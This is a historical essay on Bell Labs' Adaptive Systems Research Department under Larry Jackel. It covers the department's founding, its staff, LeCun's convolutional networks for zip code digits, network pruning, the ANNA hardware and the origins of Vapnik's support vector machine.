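# The Adaptive Systems Research Department at Bell Labs under Larry Jackel, 1980s to 1996

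## How the department was founded, staffed and run

The Adaptive Systems Research Department was a machine learning group at AT&T Bell Laboratories in Holmdel, New Jersey. The physicist Larry Jackel led it from the 1980s until AT&T split up in 1996. People remember it for developing two major machine learning methods within a few years of each other. Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits, and Vladimir Vapnik, Isabelle Guyon, Bernhard Boser and Corinna Cortes developed the support vector machine. The two groups shared a corridor and disagreed about whether to judge a learning method by its results or by its theory.

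Most accounts of daily life in the department come from its members, decades later. Some of what they remember can be checked against author lists and a few documents from the 1980s.

### AT&T after the telephone monopoly

For most of the twentieth century AT&T ran American telephone service as a regulated monopoly, and Bell Labs was its research arm. In January 1982 the company settled a federal antitrust case by agreeing to give up the regional companies that provided local service. In return, according to the historian Harry Law in *Bell Labs and the ‘neural’ network, 1986–1996*, AT&T kept its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, and won release from a 1956 decree that had barred it from the general sale of computers. Bell Telephone Laboratories became AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1984. AT&T's assets fell from about $152 billion in 1983 to $34 billion a year later, according to the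 Washington Post, which Law cites.

Research at Bell Labs was now a corporate expense, which AT&T spread across its remaining businesses. Previously, 2.5 per cent of every telephone bill had gone to AT&T for central services, and part of that had paid for research. Arno Penzias, the vice-president for research at Bell Labs, described the change to a seminar in April 1984, according to notes in the MIT Research Program on Communications Policy's *Research at Bell* (1984). Robert Lucky, who ran communications research at Bell Labs, told an interviewer in 1999 that "the blue sky thinking" disappeared along with the old fee. Law places the neural network programme in this setting, when AT&T was newly allowed to sell computers and newly needed to earn money from its science.

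Lucky was looking back over fifteen years, though, and people who spoke closer to the time put the change later. Penzias told the 1984 seminar that the labs would stay "very much the same", though he expected a faster pace and warned that discoveries might be patented before they were published in journals. As a vice-president, Penzias had reasons to sound calm, but Begley (1988), in *Inside Bell Labs*, also reported that researchers had never felt freer, although some lab heads saw major changes since the break-up. Norman Wilson (2020), in a mailing-list post titled *AT&T Research*, remembered good morale in the research group he joined in 1984 and a management that "stayed out of our way".

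Policy changed sharply in July 1990, when Penzias told the assembled research staff that the era of university-style research was over and that departments would have to respond more directly to AT&T's business units. Even then, general corporate funds still covered 90 per cent or more of research, one of the labs' research directors told Physics Today (*Bell Labs Reorganizes Research for More Competitive Environment*, 1991). Managers also planned to move money from the physical sciences to software over about five years, which probably suited the department's physicists, who were already making that move. The department therefore seems to have spent its early years in a laboratory where money was a concern but researchers were largely left alone. By the time the demand for useful results grew stronger, the department already had some.

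### Two device physicists and a plan for silicon

Law dates the founding to 1984 and credits it to Richard Howard, head of the Microelectronics Research Department, and Jackel, head of the Device Structure Research Department. In a 1987 promotional film, AT&T said the unit would imitate neural networks on a large scale by building "highly connected silicon networks that process information continuously and collectively". Members of the group argued in a technical report that year that speech recognition and computer vision seemed out of reach for conventional computers, however much the technology advanced, and that machines with some features of the brain might do better.

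The founding date of 1984 is uncertain. Law's source for it is an article that LeCun, Jackel and colleagues published in November 1989, and his own study of the group's research starts in 1986. *Microfabrication of Electronic Neural Networks*, by Holmdel researchers in August 1986, describes a set of small chips as "one of the first steps in our program". The abstract of a talk that October, *Neural Network Chips and Applications* (1986), refers to work "done at Holmdel" without naming a department. LeCun's *Biographical Sketch* uses the department's full name for his arrival in 1988, but he wrote it much later. These dates could fit a department that existed for two years before it had chips to show, or a device-physics department that Jackel took over in 1984 and that changed its subject first and its name afterwards.

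Both founders trained in physics rather than computer science. Jackel earned his doctorate in experimental physics at Cornell, with a thesis on superconducting electronics. According to NVIDIA's biographical note *Larry Jackel*, he created and managed Bell Labs groups in both microfabrication (the making of very small structures) and machine learning. Howard had a doctorate in applied physics from Stanford and spent his whole career at the labs. He told Physics Today that researchers there could still make big changes of direction. He worked on superconductors for power transmission, then superconductors in microelectronics, then chip fabrication, then neural networks and learning theory.

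### Why physicists took up neural networks

A neural network is a program or circuit of simple connected units. Each unit adds up its incoming signals and produces an output from the total. Every connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight, which sets how much one unit's output counts in another unit's sum. Two networks with the same wiring but different weights can do different jobs.

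In 1982 John Hopfield, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, published a neural network that works as a memory. Kleinfeld (2024) explains the mathematics in *Nobel honors for John Hopfield, who ushered attractor dynamics into neuroscience*. Every unit connects to every other, and the state of unit i, Sᵢ, is either +1 or −1. When a unit updates, its new state is the sign of the weighted sum of the other units' states, Σⱼ WᵢⱼSⱼ. The network stores a pattern x by making each weight Wᵢⱼ proportional to xᵢxⱼ, and stores several patterns by adding their products together.

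Suppose the network starts from a damaged copy of a stored pattern. If most of the units are right, they outweigh the wrong ones in every sum, and successive updates restore the whole pattern. Hopfield also assigned an energy to each state of the network, E = −Σ WᵢⱼSᵢSⱼ, where the sum runs over all pairs of different units. With symmetric weights, no update can raise E, so the network settles at a low point of E. The stored patterns are at such low points.

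Physicists already knew that formula because it has the same form as the energy of a spin glass, a disordered magnetic material in which some pairs of atoms tend to align and others tend to oppose each other. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* treats the two systems as formally equivalent. Spin glasses were a difficult and active research subject in the early 1980s, and theorists almost immediately applied their methods to Hopfield's model. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky published an analysis of how the model behaves under different conditions. A large network can recall its stored patterns up to a limit of about 0.14 patterns per unit, above which recall collapses. Cortes, a physics student in Copenhagen in those years, told the ACM (2023), a computing society, that physicists were coming into neural networks from spin glass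 theory.

Hopfield was also a colleague. The American Institute of Physics' *Hopfield, John J* lists him on the technical staff of Bell Labs from 1973 until 1989. It lists a new post from 1984, but this may only reflect his employer's change of name that year. In the early 1980s he worked there a quarter of his time while also a professor in California. Kleinfeld writes that in 1981 Hopfield persuaded Penzias to start research in neuroscience because it might benefit computing. That research took place at Murray Hill, another Bell Labs site in New Jersey.

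By 1985 the company was holding a day of lectures on Hopfield's networks. William Softky, then a very junior employee, recalled in Fair Observer's *Nobel Prize Winner John Hopfield Changed Neurophysics* (2024) that some of the lecture diagrams looked just like the amplifier circuits he had tinkered with for years, except that Hopfield called the amplifiers neurons.

This likeness explains why device physicists became involved. In an electronic Hopfield network, each unit is an amplifier, and each weight is a resistor that joins two wires. The current through a resistor is the voltage times its conductance, so each resistor performs a multiplication, and currents that meet on a wire add up. The circuit does all its sums at once. Building it requires a dense grid of tiny wires and resistors, which was the kind of thing Howard's and Jackel's people made. Their chips of August 1986 were grids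 of 22 by 22 wires. By the 0.14 rule, which is only rough at that size, such a network holds about three patterns. This small capacity explains the interest in large networks, which are difficult to make because doubling the number of units roughly quadruples the number of connections.

### Learning from examples

A formula sets the weights of a Hopfield network, but the networks the department later became known for learned theirs from examples by backpropagation. Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart, LeCun and others worked on backpropagation independently in the 1980s.

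Backpropagation trains a network whose units are arranged in layers. When the network receives an image of a 7, the signal passes forward from layer to layer, and the last layer produces a score for each of the ten digits. The algorithm compares the scores with the correct answer to get an error, E. It then goes backwards through the layers and calculates, for every weight w, how much E would change if w changed slightly. It moves each weight a small step to lower E, so that w becomes w − η(∂E/∂w), where η sets the size of the step. The process is repeated over thousands of examples.

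LeCun told Tom Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field, that researchers in the 1960s had looked for a procedure of this kind and failed mostly because their units were binary. A binary unit jumps between two values, so a slight change in a weight usually has no effect on it, and the calculation doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

A system learns from a set of examples called its training set. A network with enough weights can get all of them right by fitting accidental features of those examples, so researchers keep back a separate test set and count the errors on that. A trained system's performance on examples it has not seen is called its generalization. Everyone in the department wanted good generalization, but they disagreed over whether a test set was enough to establish it or whether a theory should guarantee it beforehand.

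### Who came, and how they got there

Hans Peter Graf, a hardware specialist, and John Denker were early members. With the two founders, they co-wrote *VLSI Implementation of a Neural Network Memory with Several Hundreds of Neurons* (Graf, Jackel and colleagues, 1986), a paper from the 1986 meeting at Snowbird, Utah. Denker edited the volume that contains it. The paper came a year before the 1987 paper that Law counts as the group's first major work on neural networks.

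LeCun trained as an electrical engineer in Paris and had to find an adviser willing to sign the papers for a doctorate on a subject the adviser did not work on. He met Hinton at a workshop in France in 1985, finished the doctorate in 1987 and went to Toronto as a postdoc in Hinton's group. Bell Labs recruited him from there, and he arrived in October 1988 with a working program that he had begun in France with Léon Bottou. Bottou was a student who needed a final-year project and, as LeCun tells it, could find nobody else in the country working on neural networks. In Toronto, where Hinton saw him writing code all the time and thought he was doing nothing, LeCun added the features needed for convolutional networks.

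In *Data Mining History*, Guyon writes that she joined Bell Labs after working in Paris in 1989, where she and her doctoral advisers compared neural networks with other methods. Yet she co-authored *An application of neural net chips*, a July 1988 conference paper with Jackel, Graf and colleagues, and a second paper with the Holmdel group that year, so she was evidently working with them before the Paris comparison. An early visit followed by a permanent job would explain the discrepancy. Her husband, Boser, built hardware for neural networks in the department and was publishing with LeCun by 1989.

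Cortes first came to Jackel's group as a summer intern on her way to graduate school in Rochester. Her adviser in Copenhagen, the physicist John Hertz, arranged the internship. She doesn't give the year, but she met LeCun there, so it was the summer of 1989 at the earliest. She ended up spending most of her graduate years at Bell Labs and took a job there afterwards.

Vapnik came from Moscow, where he had worked on the theory of learning since the 1960s. Cortes told the ACM that she met him later than the others, so he too cannot have arrived before the summer of 1989. According to Guyon, he was sharing her office by 1991. In a conference paper from that year, he also cites a private communication from Eduard Säckinger and Jane Bromley, who were then writing papers with LeCun and Jackel.

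Bottou's time in the department is harder to establish. Cortes names him among the people she met as an intern, and Guyon lists him among her colleagues of the 1990s. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a 1995 paper by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, has an asterisk next to his name in the author list above the Bell Labs address. He may have had another employer by then, and he may have joined and left the department more than once.

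There is even less evidence about Yoshua Bengio. Guyon counts him as a colleague too, and LeCun describes working with him in the first half of the 1990s on systems that read whole words and cheques. *Bell Labs*, an unsigned web history, describes him as briefly a postdoc there, which fits these accounts but is weak evidence. The evidence is clearer for Patrice Simard, whom LeCun remembers as a postdoc who became a permanent researcher.

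Much of the department's hiring came through personal connections. Hertz knew to send a student there, LeCun had already written software with Bottou, and Guyon and Boser were married.

### How the place worked

LeCun told Mitchell that when he arrived, the group had a "huge" set of handwritten postcode digits and gave him a big computer. Within two months he had better results on those digits than anyone else. He remembered about 7,000 images, some 5,000 of them for training, but said he was giving orders of magnitude. According to Law, the database that LeCun's team used in its 1990 paper had 9,298 digits, all from envelopes that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York.

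The department worked quickly in those two months, and much of that speed was due to people outside it. Postal workers had collected the envelopes, and researchers at the State University of New York, under contract to the Postal Service, had worked out how to cut each postcode into separate digits. LeCun and his colleagues later called separating the digits a very difficult problem. Law argues that talk of machines that "recognize" digits hid this labour. Because the data was shared, a newcomer could test an idea at once on the same digits as everybody else.

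Guyon remembers "heated discussions" with Vapnik in their office, when everyone else was working on layered neural networks and he was promoting his own method from the 1960s. She calls the group stimulating but also competitive. Cortes remembers "a very exciting time and a great department". Both accounts come from people who did well there, and Guyon's is more useful because it includes the arguments and competition.

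The department also published freely for a company laboratory. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described the digit reader's design and gave its error rate, and LeCun dates the patent filing to 1990. Penzias had warned in 1984 that patents might come before publication, but in this case, the most important one, publication came first. Attitudes were changing by 1990, and in 1991 Howard told Physics Today that the lab "aggressively protects its intellectual property".

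There is little evidence of how Jackel managed. LeCun, Guyon and Cortes praise the place and their colleagues but say almost nothing about how he set goals or handled disputes. He and Howard continued to work as scientists. Both co-wrote the 1989 digit paper, and Jackel co-wrote the 1995 comparison with LeCun, Cortes, Guyon and Vapnik. He also recorded a video of LeCun and others celebrating as a network read some oddly written digits. The IEEE, an engineering society, made him a Fellow in 1992. Its citation, which *Lawrence D. Jackel* reproduces, is one of the few judgments of him from the time, and mentions his "leadership in the applications of neural networks to pattern recognition".

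Jackel's other long commitment was the Snowbird workshop, which met every year from 1986. LeCun told Mitchell that Jackel mostly ran it. LeCun first went in 1987, the year before Bell Labs hired him, so the two may well have met there. One year the organizers invited specialists in Bayesian networks at the suggestion of Michael Jordan, a researcher LeCun had known since a 1986 summer school. These networks represent a problem as variables linked by probabilities, and until then people had mostly built them by hand. LeCun found the method too simple in what it could learn and never took it up, but he credits that meeting with bringing its inventors and machine learning researchers together.

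## The case for networks that learn their own features

LeCun wanted networks to learn their own features, but he and his colleagues argued that a network generalizes well only if its designers build in some knowledge of the problem. If every unit connects to every pixel, a network powerful enough to read digits has far too many weights to do well on new digits. Their rule was to use as few adjustable weights as possible without making the network too weak for the job.

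LeCun and colleagues built a modest amount of knowledge about recognizing shapes into the network's connections. A program can recognize a shape by finding small local features, such as the end of a stroke, and combining them. A detector that is useful in one part of an image is probably useful in other parts too, and the program needs only the approximate position of each feature it finds. The network learned through training which features to detect.

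### Features designed by hand, 1988

People had designed nearly everything in the department's first digit reader except the last stage. Denker, Gardner and colleagues described the system in 1988 in *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*. It used about 10,000 digits from zip codes, the American postcodes, on envelopes that had passed through Buffalo.

The program first scaled each digit to a standard size and corrected its slant. Then it skeletonized the digit, shaving pixels off the edges of thick strokes until every line was as thin as possible, because the width of the pen has nothing to do with which digit someone wrote. The group had drawn 49 templates, each a 7-by-7-pixel pattern meant to detect a specific feature, such as the right-hand end of a horizontal stroke. The program slid each template across the skeletonized image and recorded where it matched. It combined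 the results into 18 maps and reduced each map to a coarse 3-by-5 grid, so the classifier received 270 numbers instead of an image.

Only the classifier learned from examples. The group tried several kinds, and a network with two layers of weights performed best, but only with good preprocessing and a large training set. It misclassified about 6 per cent of the digits. When it rejected the 14 per cent it classified with the least confidence, it misclassified 1 per cent of the rest.

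Denker and colleagues also gave their three best classifiers the plain bitmaps, without skeletons or templates. Errors rose at least fivefold, which suggests a rate of around 30 per cent. They concluded that without careful engineering "a direct adaptive network attack would not succeed".

### The 1989 network, layer by layer

LeCun arrived that October, and within about a year he and several of the same authors had made the direct approach work. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) still slid small templates across an image but used backpropagation to set the numbers in them.

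The input is an image of 16 by 16 pixels. The first layer, H1, has 12 feature maps, each a grid of 8 by 8 units. Each unit takes input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and the patches of neighboring units are two pixels apart. All 64 units in a map use the same 25 weights, an arrangement called weight sharing, so the map detects one feature in 64 places. Each unit also has its own bias, an adjustable constant that it adds to its weighted sum of inputs. The layer has 12 × 25 = 300 shared weights and 768 biases, or 1,068 adjustable values. Without sharing, it would need a separate value for each of its 19,968 connections.

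The second layer, H2, repeats the procedure on the first layer's output. It has 12 maps of 4 by 4 units, and each unit takes input from a 5 by 5 patch in each of eight H1 maps. A unit can therefore respond to combinations of features, such as two strokes that meet. H3 has 30 units, each connected to every unit in H2, and they feed ten output units, one for each digit. Training pushes the correct output unit toward +1 and the other nine toward −1. In use, the network's answer is the digit whose unit has the highest output.

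| Layer | Units | Inputs per unit, with bias | Connections | Adjustable values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 768 | 26 | 19,968 | 1,068 |
| H2 | 192 | 201 | 38,592 | 2,592 |
| H3 | 30 | 193 | 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Output | 10 | 31 | 310 | 310 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 64,660 | 9,760 |

The layer sizes thus give both totals that people usually quote for this network. *LeCun 1989 CNN*, an online reconstruction that reads digits drawn by visitors, lists matching counts of adjustable values, layer by layer. Most of these values are in H3, where units don't share weights.

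LeCun and colleagues credited weight sharing to Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams, who described it in 1986. They compared their own layers to the Neocognitron, a network that Kunihiko Fukushima published in 1980. Fukushima's network learned its features without being told the right answers. LeCun and colleagues thought backpropagation was better suited to sorting images into known classes.

They trained the network on 7,291 digits for about three days and tested it on 2,007 others. It made 10 mistakes on the training set and 102 on the test set, an error rate of 5 per cent. This was only slightly better than the 6 per cent of the year before, and the two figures are hard to compare closely because Denker and colleagues had not said how many digits they kept for testing. A better comparison is with ordinary classifiers given bitmaps of the same size, which had done at least five times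 worse than with hand-made features. A network with the right wiring now did about as well as the whole hand-made system, and the group had replaced months of design with three days of computer time.

### Removing weights

If networks with fewer adjustable weights generalize better, a designer needs to know which weights to remove. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla showed that the smallest weights, though the obvious candidates, are often a poor choice, and they developed a better method.

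After training, the network is near a low point of the error E, so a slight change in any weight barely affects E. The effect of a larger change depends on how sharply E curves upwards as the weight moves. If a weight has the value u, and h is the curvature (the second derivative of E with respect to u), setting the weight to zero raises the error by roughly ½hu². Le Cun and colleagues called this quantity the weight's saliency. A small weight can have a higher saliency than a large one if E curves more sharply in its direction. The method is to train the network, compute every weight's saliency, delete the weights with the lowest, and train again.

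They first used it as a guide to redesigning the 1989 network. The charts showed, to their surprise, that whole groups of weights were expendable. They cut out the second-to-last layer, H3, and halved the number of adjustable values. The average squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by half on the test set, yet the network misread fewer test digits than before. After further changes, the network had 2,578 adjustable values. They then used the method to delete weights automatically, and after retraining, the network performed almost as well with 1,500 of them gone.

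The formula treats each deletion as independent of the others. Le Cun and colleagues accepted this because a full table of how the weights interact would have had about 6.5 million entries. Their predictions were accurate for about the first 800 deletions and then became too optimistic. Hassibi and Stork (1992) objected in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* that the method often removes the wrong weights, and they proposed a version that uses the full table.

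LeCun and colleagues presented the slimmed-down network at a conference in Denver in 1989, and the proceedings came out in 1990. Its layers of feature maps alternate with layers that average neighbouring units, which blurs the exact position of each feature. Each of its 2,578 adjustable values controls, on average, about 38 of its 98,442 connections, compared with fewer than seven connections per value in the earlier network.

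The network's error rate on handwritten digits was 4.6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the 1989 network, a gain of about ten digits. The reported rate was lower, at 3.4 per cent, because LeCun and colleagues had added 700 printed digits to the 2,007 handwritten ones in the test set, and the network got every printed digit right. By the group's own analysis, a quarter of its roughly 92 errors came from mislabelled digits. That is about 23 errors, more than the gain over the 1989 network.

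Two other results support the smaller network more strongly. It had to reject 9 per cent of the handwritten digits to bring its error rate down to 1 per cent, whereas the 1988 system had to reject 14 per cent. However, the group chose the rejection thresholds on the test set itself, which makes this result look better than it should. The smaller network's error rate on the training set was 1.1 per cent, much higher than the 1989 network's 0.14 per cent. Yet it did at least as well on new examples, as expected from the argument for fewer weights.

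How much room for improvement was left is uncertain. Law compares the 1988 result with the group's estimate of human error, 2.5 per cent. That estimate comes from Vapnik's 1991 paper, which cites a private communication from Säckinger and Bromley, so it is hard to know how they measured it. If people read the same cropped images and Säckinger and Bromley marked their answers against the same labels, some of the "errors" were correct readings of mislabelled images.

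Cutting weights was one way to put knowledge into a network. Simard, Victorri and colleagues described another in *Tangent Prop*, for knowledge about which changes to an image should not affect the answer. A 3 tilted slightly is still a 3, for example. The usual way to teach this was to add tilted copies to the training set, but the copies are so similar to the originals that each adds little information, and training becomes slow. Tangent Prop instead adds a second term to the error, which measures how much the network's output would change if the image began to tilt or shift. Training pushes that change towards zero. On a small artificial problem, this was about ten times faster than using distorted copies. It also helped on a set of 480 handwritten digits. Tests on the full zip code data were still under way when the paper was written, so it gives stronger evidence for the idea than for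 its value in reading mail. The Postal Service paid for the invention under a contract.

### Why the group built its own chips

Each time a network of this kind reads a digit, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition per connection. The 1990 network ran on a commercial AT&T signal processor that could do at most 12.5 million of these multiply-and-add steps a second, and it classified a little over 30 digits a second. Reading 1,000 digits a second with a network of 136,000 connections would take 136 million of these steps a second, about eleven times the processor's peak. In a 1990 passage quoted by Law, Graf and his co-workers called neural networks "computationally very expensive" and gave this as their reason for building special hardware.

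Their early chips were memories of the Hopfield type and weren't designed for images, but a circuit that adds up many weighted signals at once can also compare a patch of an image with many templates at once. In 1988 Denker and colleagues used one of Graf's chips this way to skeletonize digits and find features. The chip compared one patch with a whole set of templates in a single cycle, and the program then moved on to the next patch. Graf's group followed it in 1990 with Net32K, a chip with about 32,000 connections that users could rearrange for different networks.

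In 1991, Boser, Säckinger and others designed ANNA (Analog Neural Network Arithmetic unit), a chip that computed a network's weighted sums with a mixture of analog and digital circuits. *An analog neural network processor and its application to high-speed character recognition* (1991) reported that it could do up to 2,000 multiplications and additions at once. Its layout particularly suited convolutional networks. Weight sharing also helps in hardware, because a chip can reuse one small set of weights for patch after patch.

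Analog arithmetic is fast but imprecise, yet the imprecision did not make the chip misread more digits. In *Application of the ANNA neural network chip to high-speed character recognition*, Säckinger, Boser and colleagues (1992) ran a network of 136,000 connections on the chip at 1,000 characters a second. The error rate was about 5 per cent, essentially the same as in a precise simulation on an ordinary computer.

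That speed is for the network alone. With a camera attached, the 1990 system had managed only 10 to 12 digits a second, and the main delay was in scaling the images, a step ANNA did not perform. In *A Neurocomputer Board Based on the ANNA Neural Network Chip*, Sackinger, Boser and Jackel addressed this by putting the chip on a board with a signal processor that handled the steps before and after the network. They found that the board ran networks 10 to 100 times faster than the signal processor alone.

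### Who else did the reading

Law accepts the error rates but objects to how AT&T and its researchers described the networks. In Law's view, they borrowed the language of brains, which made the networks seem to read the mail unaided. Talk of artificial eyes and neurons hid the postal workers and contractors who had prepared the digits, and the clerks who read whatever the machines could not once the systems were in use.

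What the public heard is good evidence for this. In 1987 the Financial Times wrote of a chip that mimicked brain cells. In 1991 R & D Magazine wrote, "They think like you and me." The next year Robert Ford, who worked in public relations at Bell Labs, promised that the research would relieve people of drudgery. Popular accounts still leave out the contractors. For example, Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters* describes the 9,298 images as scanned zip codes, but they were single digits that somebody had already separated.

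The group's own results also support Law, more strongly than Law points out. About half of the 1990 network's errors came from digits that the contractors had cut badly, often 5s that had lost a piece. The quality of the cutting limited how low the error rate could go, whatever the network's weights.

The technical papers, however, name the people Law says they hid. Denker and colleagues credited the contractors in 1988 and called finding the zip code on an envelope "a hard task in itself". The 1990 paper credits them again and thanks them. Law emphasizes the phrase "minimal preprocessing" in the 1989 paper and writes that the group "later" admitted that separating digits was very difficult, but Law's own footnotes place both remarks on the same page of the same paper. "Minimal preprocessing" is still a little generous, since it covers only what the group did after the contractors had finished.

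Law also says that the group trained the 1989 network on skeletonized images, which appears to be a mistake. The abstract of *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* describes a single network that learns everything from the normalized image to the final answer. For the 1990 network, LeCun and colleagues listed removing stray marks, scaling the digit to 16 by 16 pixels and adjusting the grey levels, but not skeletonization, which thins the strokes. The 1988 system used skeletonization, and doing without it was a major aim of the later systems. Law also describes the 1988 system as working from raw bitmaps with 6 per cent error, but raw bitmaps made it fail. Correcting this error strengthens Law's argument, because the 1988 result depended even more on human design than Law's description suggests.

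A similar confusion affects the evidence about brains. Law credits Denker and colleagues with remarking that some of the network's feature detectors looked remarkably like those in biological vision, but the footnote cites LeCun's 1989 paper. The resemblance was a finding, if a loose one, because the 1989 network learned its detectors in training. It would have meant little in 1988, when the group had designed its templates with studies of animal vision in mind.

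In 1993 Craig Nohl of Bell Labs told the San Francisco Chronicle that the system could read about three-quarters of handwritten zip codes and sent the rest to a person. Denker and colleagues had already written in 1988 that the aim was to minimize the cost of the whole operation, and that passing a digit to the Post Office to sort out was costly but much cheaper than sending a letter to the wrong place. The share of letters needing a clerk can be estimated from the 1990 network, which refused 9 per cent of handwritten digits. With five-digit zip codes, 9 per cent would go to a clerk if the refused digits always came together in the same zip codes, and about 38 per cent would if they were scattered at random. The quarter Nohl reported, for a later system, falls between the two.

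## The case for choosing a learning machine by theory

LeCun and his colleagues defended their networks by their error rates on a test set, but Vapnik wanted a reason to expect few errors before testing. His 1991 paper *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* compared two ways of choosing a rule and tried both on zip codes. Empirical risk minimization, the usual way, picks the rule with the fewest errors on the training set. Structural risk minimization also takes account of the machine's capacity. Vapnik and his co-authors later added a second requirement, that training should always end at the same best solution, which backpropagation does not guarantee.

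### Why a perfect fit may prove nothing

If the labels on a hundred handwritten digits are shuffled, they no longer contain anything to learn. If a machine can still fit all hundred, its perfect score on the correctly labelled digits is no evidence that it will read the next one correctly. A machine that fits the real labels but almost never fits shuffled ones is more likely to read new digits correctly, because it had little chance of fitting the real labels by luck.

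Capacity is a measure of this flexibility. Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, defines the VC dimension of a set of rules as the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two classes in every possible way. The letters stand for Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, his collaborator in Moscow. Straight lines on a sheet of paper have a VC dimension of 3. Three points can be sorted into two classes in eight ways, and unless the points lie in a row, a line can produce each of them. No set of four points allows every division. For instance, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. For flat boundaries in n dimensions, the VC dimension is n + 1, so a machine that draws flat boundaries between images of 256 pixels has a VC dimension of 257.

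Vapnik's strongest argument is that limited capacity is necessary as well as helpful. If the VC dimension is finite, the rule with the fewest training errors approaches the best rule in the set as examples accumulate, whatever their source. If it is infinite, this fails for some source, however many examples the machine gets. The argument's weak point is that handwriting is only one source, and a machine with no guarantee for every source may still do well on it.

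### How large the guarantee is

If a rule is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its error rate on the training examples estimates its error rate on new examples, and a larger sample makes the estimate more accurate. Training, however, searches a set of rules for the one with the lowest error rate on those examples. The richer the set, the more likely it is that some bad rule does well on them by luck.

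Most such sets contain infinitely many rules, but they can label l training examples in only so many different ways. With a VC dimension of h, and l larger than h, that number is at most (el/h)ʰ, where e is about 2.718. When l is much larger than h, this is a tiny fraction of the 2ˡ conceivable labellings. A common form of the resulting bound holds with probability 1 − η:

error on new examples ≤ training error + √{[h(ln(2l/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)] / l}

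The second term grows with capacity and shrinks as the number of examples increases. At 95 per cent confidence, it is about 42 percentage points for flat boundaries on 256 pixels with 7,300 training digits. With a hundred times as many digits, it would be about 6.

A guarantee that allows a gap of 42 percentage points between training and test error is useless, since a program that had to pick out the 7s and always answered "no" would be wrong only about 10 per cent of the time. The real gap was also far smaller. When Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, trained flat boundaries on the postal digits, the boundaries misclassified an average of about 0.5 per cent of the training set, and none misclassified more than 1.5 per cent of the test set. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every source of examples and for whichever rule in the set has the largest gap.

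Structural risk minimization can work even when the bound is inaccurate. The designer arranges the rules in nested sets of increasing capacity and picks the set with the smallest sum of training error and the bound's second term. A bound that is far too high for every set can still be lowest for the set that gives the fewest errors on new data, but the designer has to find out by experiment whether this holds for a given problem.

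### Three months in 1991

The algorithm that Vapnik brought from Moscow finds the boundary with the widest margin. The Institute of Control Sciences' *Vladimir N. Vapnik* dates his and Chervonenkis's work on it to 1962–1971 and their central theorem on learning to 1968. Work on the algorithm therefore began several years before the theory that people now cite to justify it.

Guyon came to margins through physics. In Paris she had noticed minover, an algorithm by Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard, two physicists working nearby. Her first work on margins at Bell Labs used a similar method to widen the margins of layered networks. Vapnik, in the same office, was arguing for his own algorithm, and by Guyon's account, Boser ended the debate by deciding to program Vapnik's. Boser and Guyon had three months left before they moved to Berkeley.

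The program had some success with flat boundaries. Vapnik then suggested giving it products of features as well, and Guyon proposed getting the same effect with a kernel, a function she knew from an older method called potential functions. She writes that Vapnik resisted at first because Mark Aizerman, Emmanuel Braverman and Lev Rozonoer had invented that method in a competing team at his institute. Boser tried the kernel anyway, and it worked.

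The rivals, whom Chervonenkis (2015) jokingly called "the Aizermans", had contributed even more than Guyon's story suggests. Chervonenkis recalled their result that a machine needs a number of examples proportional to D²/ρ², where D is the spread of the points and ρ the gap between the classes. The formula does not include the number of dimensions. He added that the number of dimensions and D²/ρ² soon turned out to be partly interchangeable, so a wide gap can make up for a great many dimensions, and kernel machines depend on this.

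The published paper supports parts of Guyon's account. In *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992) gave Boser's address as Berkeley and noted that he had done part of the work at AT&T. They cited Aizerman's team repeatedly, so Vapnik's resistance had not kept those citations out of the paper. All three had already written a paper on structural risk minimization with Bottou and Solla, so the arguments in the office were between collaborators. In *Support Vector Machine Software*, Bottou remembers general excitement and says that Boser's program followed Vapnik's 1982 book and considered every pair of examples from opposite classes. Bottou wrote the second program, which Cortes later used as a starting point.

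Vapnik's accounts are less dramatic. His 1999 overview presents support vector machines as algorithms based on the theory and leaves out the quarrel over the kernel. He told the BBVA Foundation, which gave him a prize for this work, that the method was developed so that a machine could learn a rule nobody had given it. Guyon describes a quick experiment that combined ideas from two rival Moscow teams. These versions differ mainly in how large a role they give the theory. The dates support Guyon's, because the kernel was an older idea from another method and the margin algorithm came before the theorem.

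They also differ over credit. Cortes told the ACM that she developed the method with Vapnik, and the two shared an ACM award for it. The BBVA Foundation honoured Vapnik, Guyon and Bernhard Schölkopf, a student of Vapnik's who extended the method. Neither award included Boser. The science writer Anil Ananthaswamy, in *Machine Learning’s Arc Of History*, judges that Guyon got too little credit in the 1990s. Bottou's outline is probably the fairest. It places the margin algorithm in the 1960s, credits Boser, Guyon and Vapnik with the kernel in 1991, and credits Cortes and Vapnik with the later version that tolerates errors.

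### Finding the widest margin

The examples of one class have the label y = +1 and those of the other have y = −1. Each example x is a list of pixel values. A flat boundary consists of the points where w·x + b = 0. The list w holds the weights, b is a constant, and the dot product w·x is the sum of the pixel values after each is multiplied by its weight.

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary, so the method fixes the scale by requiring yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i, with equality for the nearest ones. The margin is then 1/|w|, where |w| is the length of w. To find the boundary with the widest margin, the method therefore minimizes w·w subject to these constraints.

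This is a quadratic programming problem, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Boser and colleagues considered this an important advantage over methods whose result depends on where training starts. Training was also quick, taking under five minutes of computing for each boundary. LeCun's 1989 network had taken about three days to train, though on a different machine.

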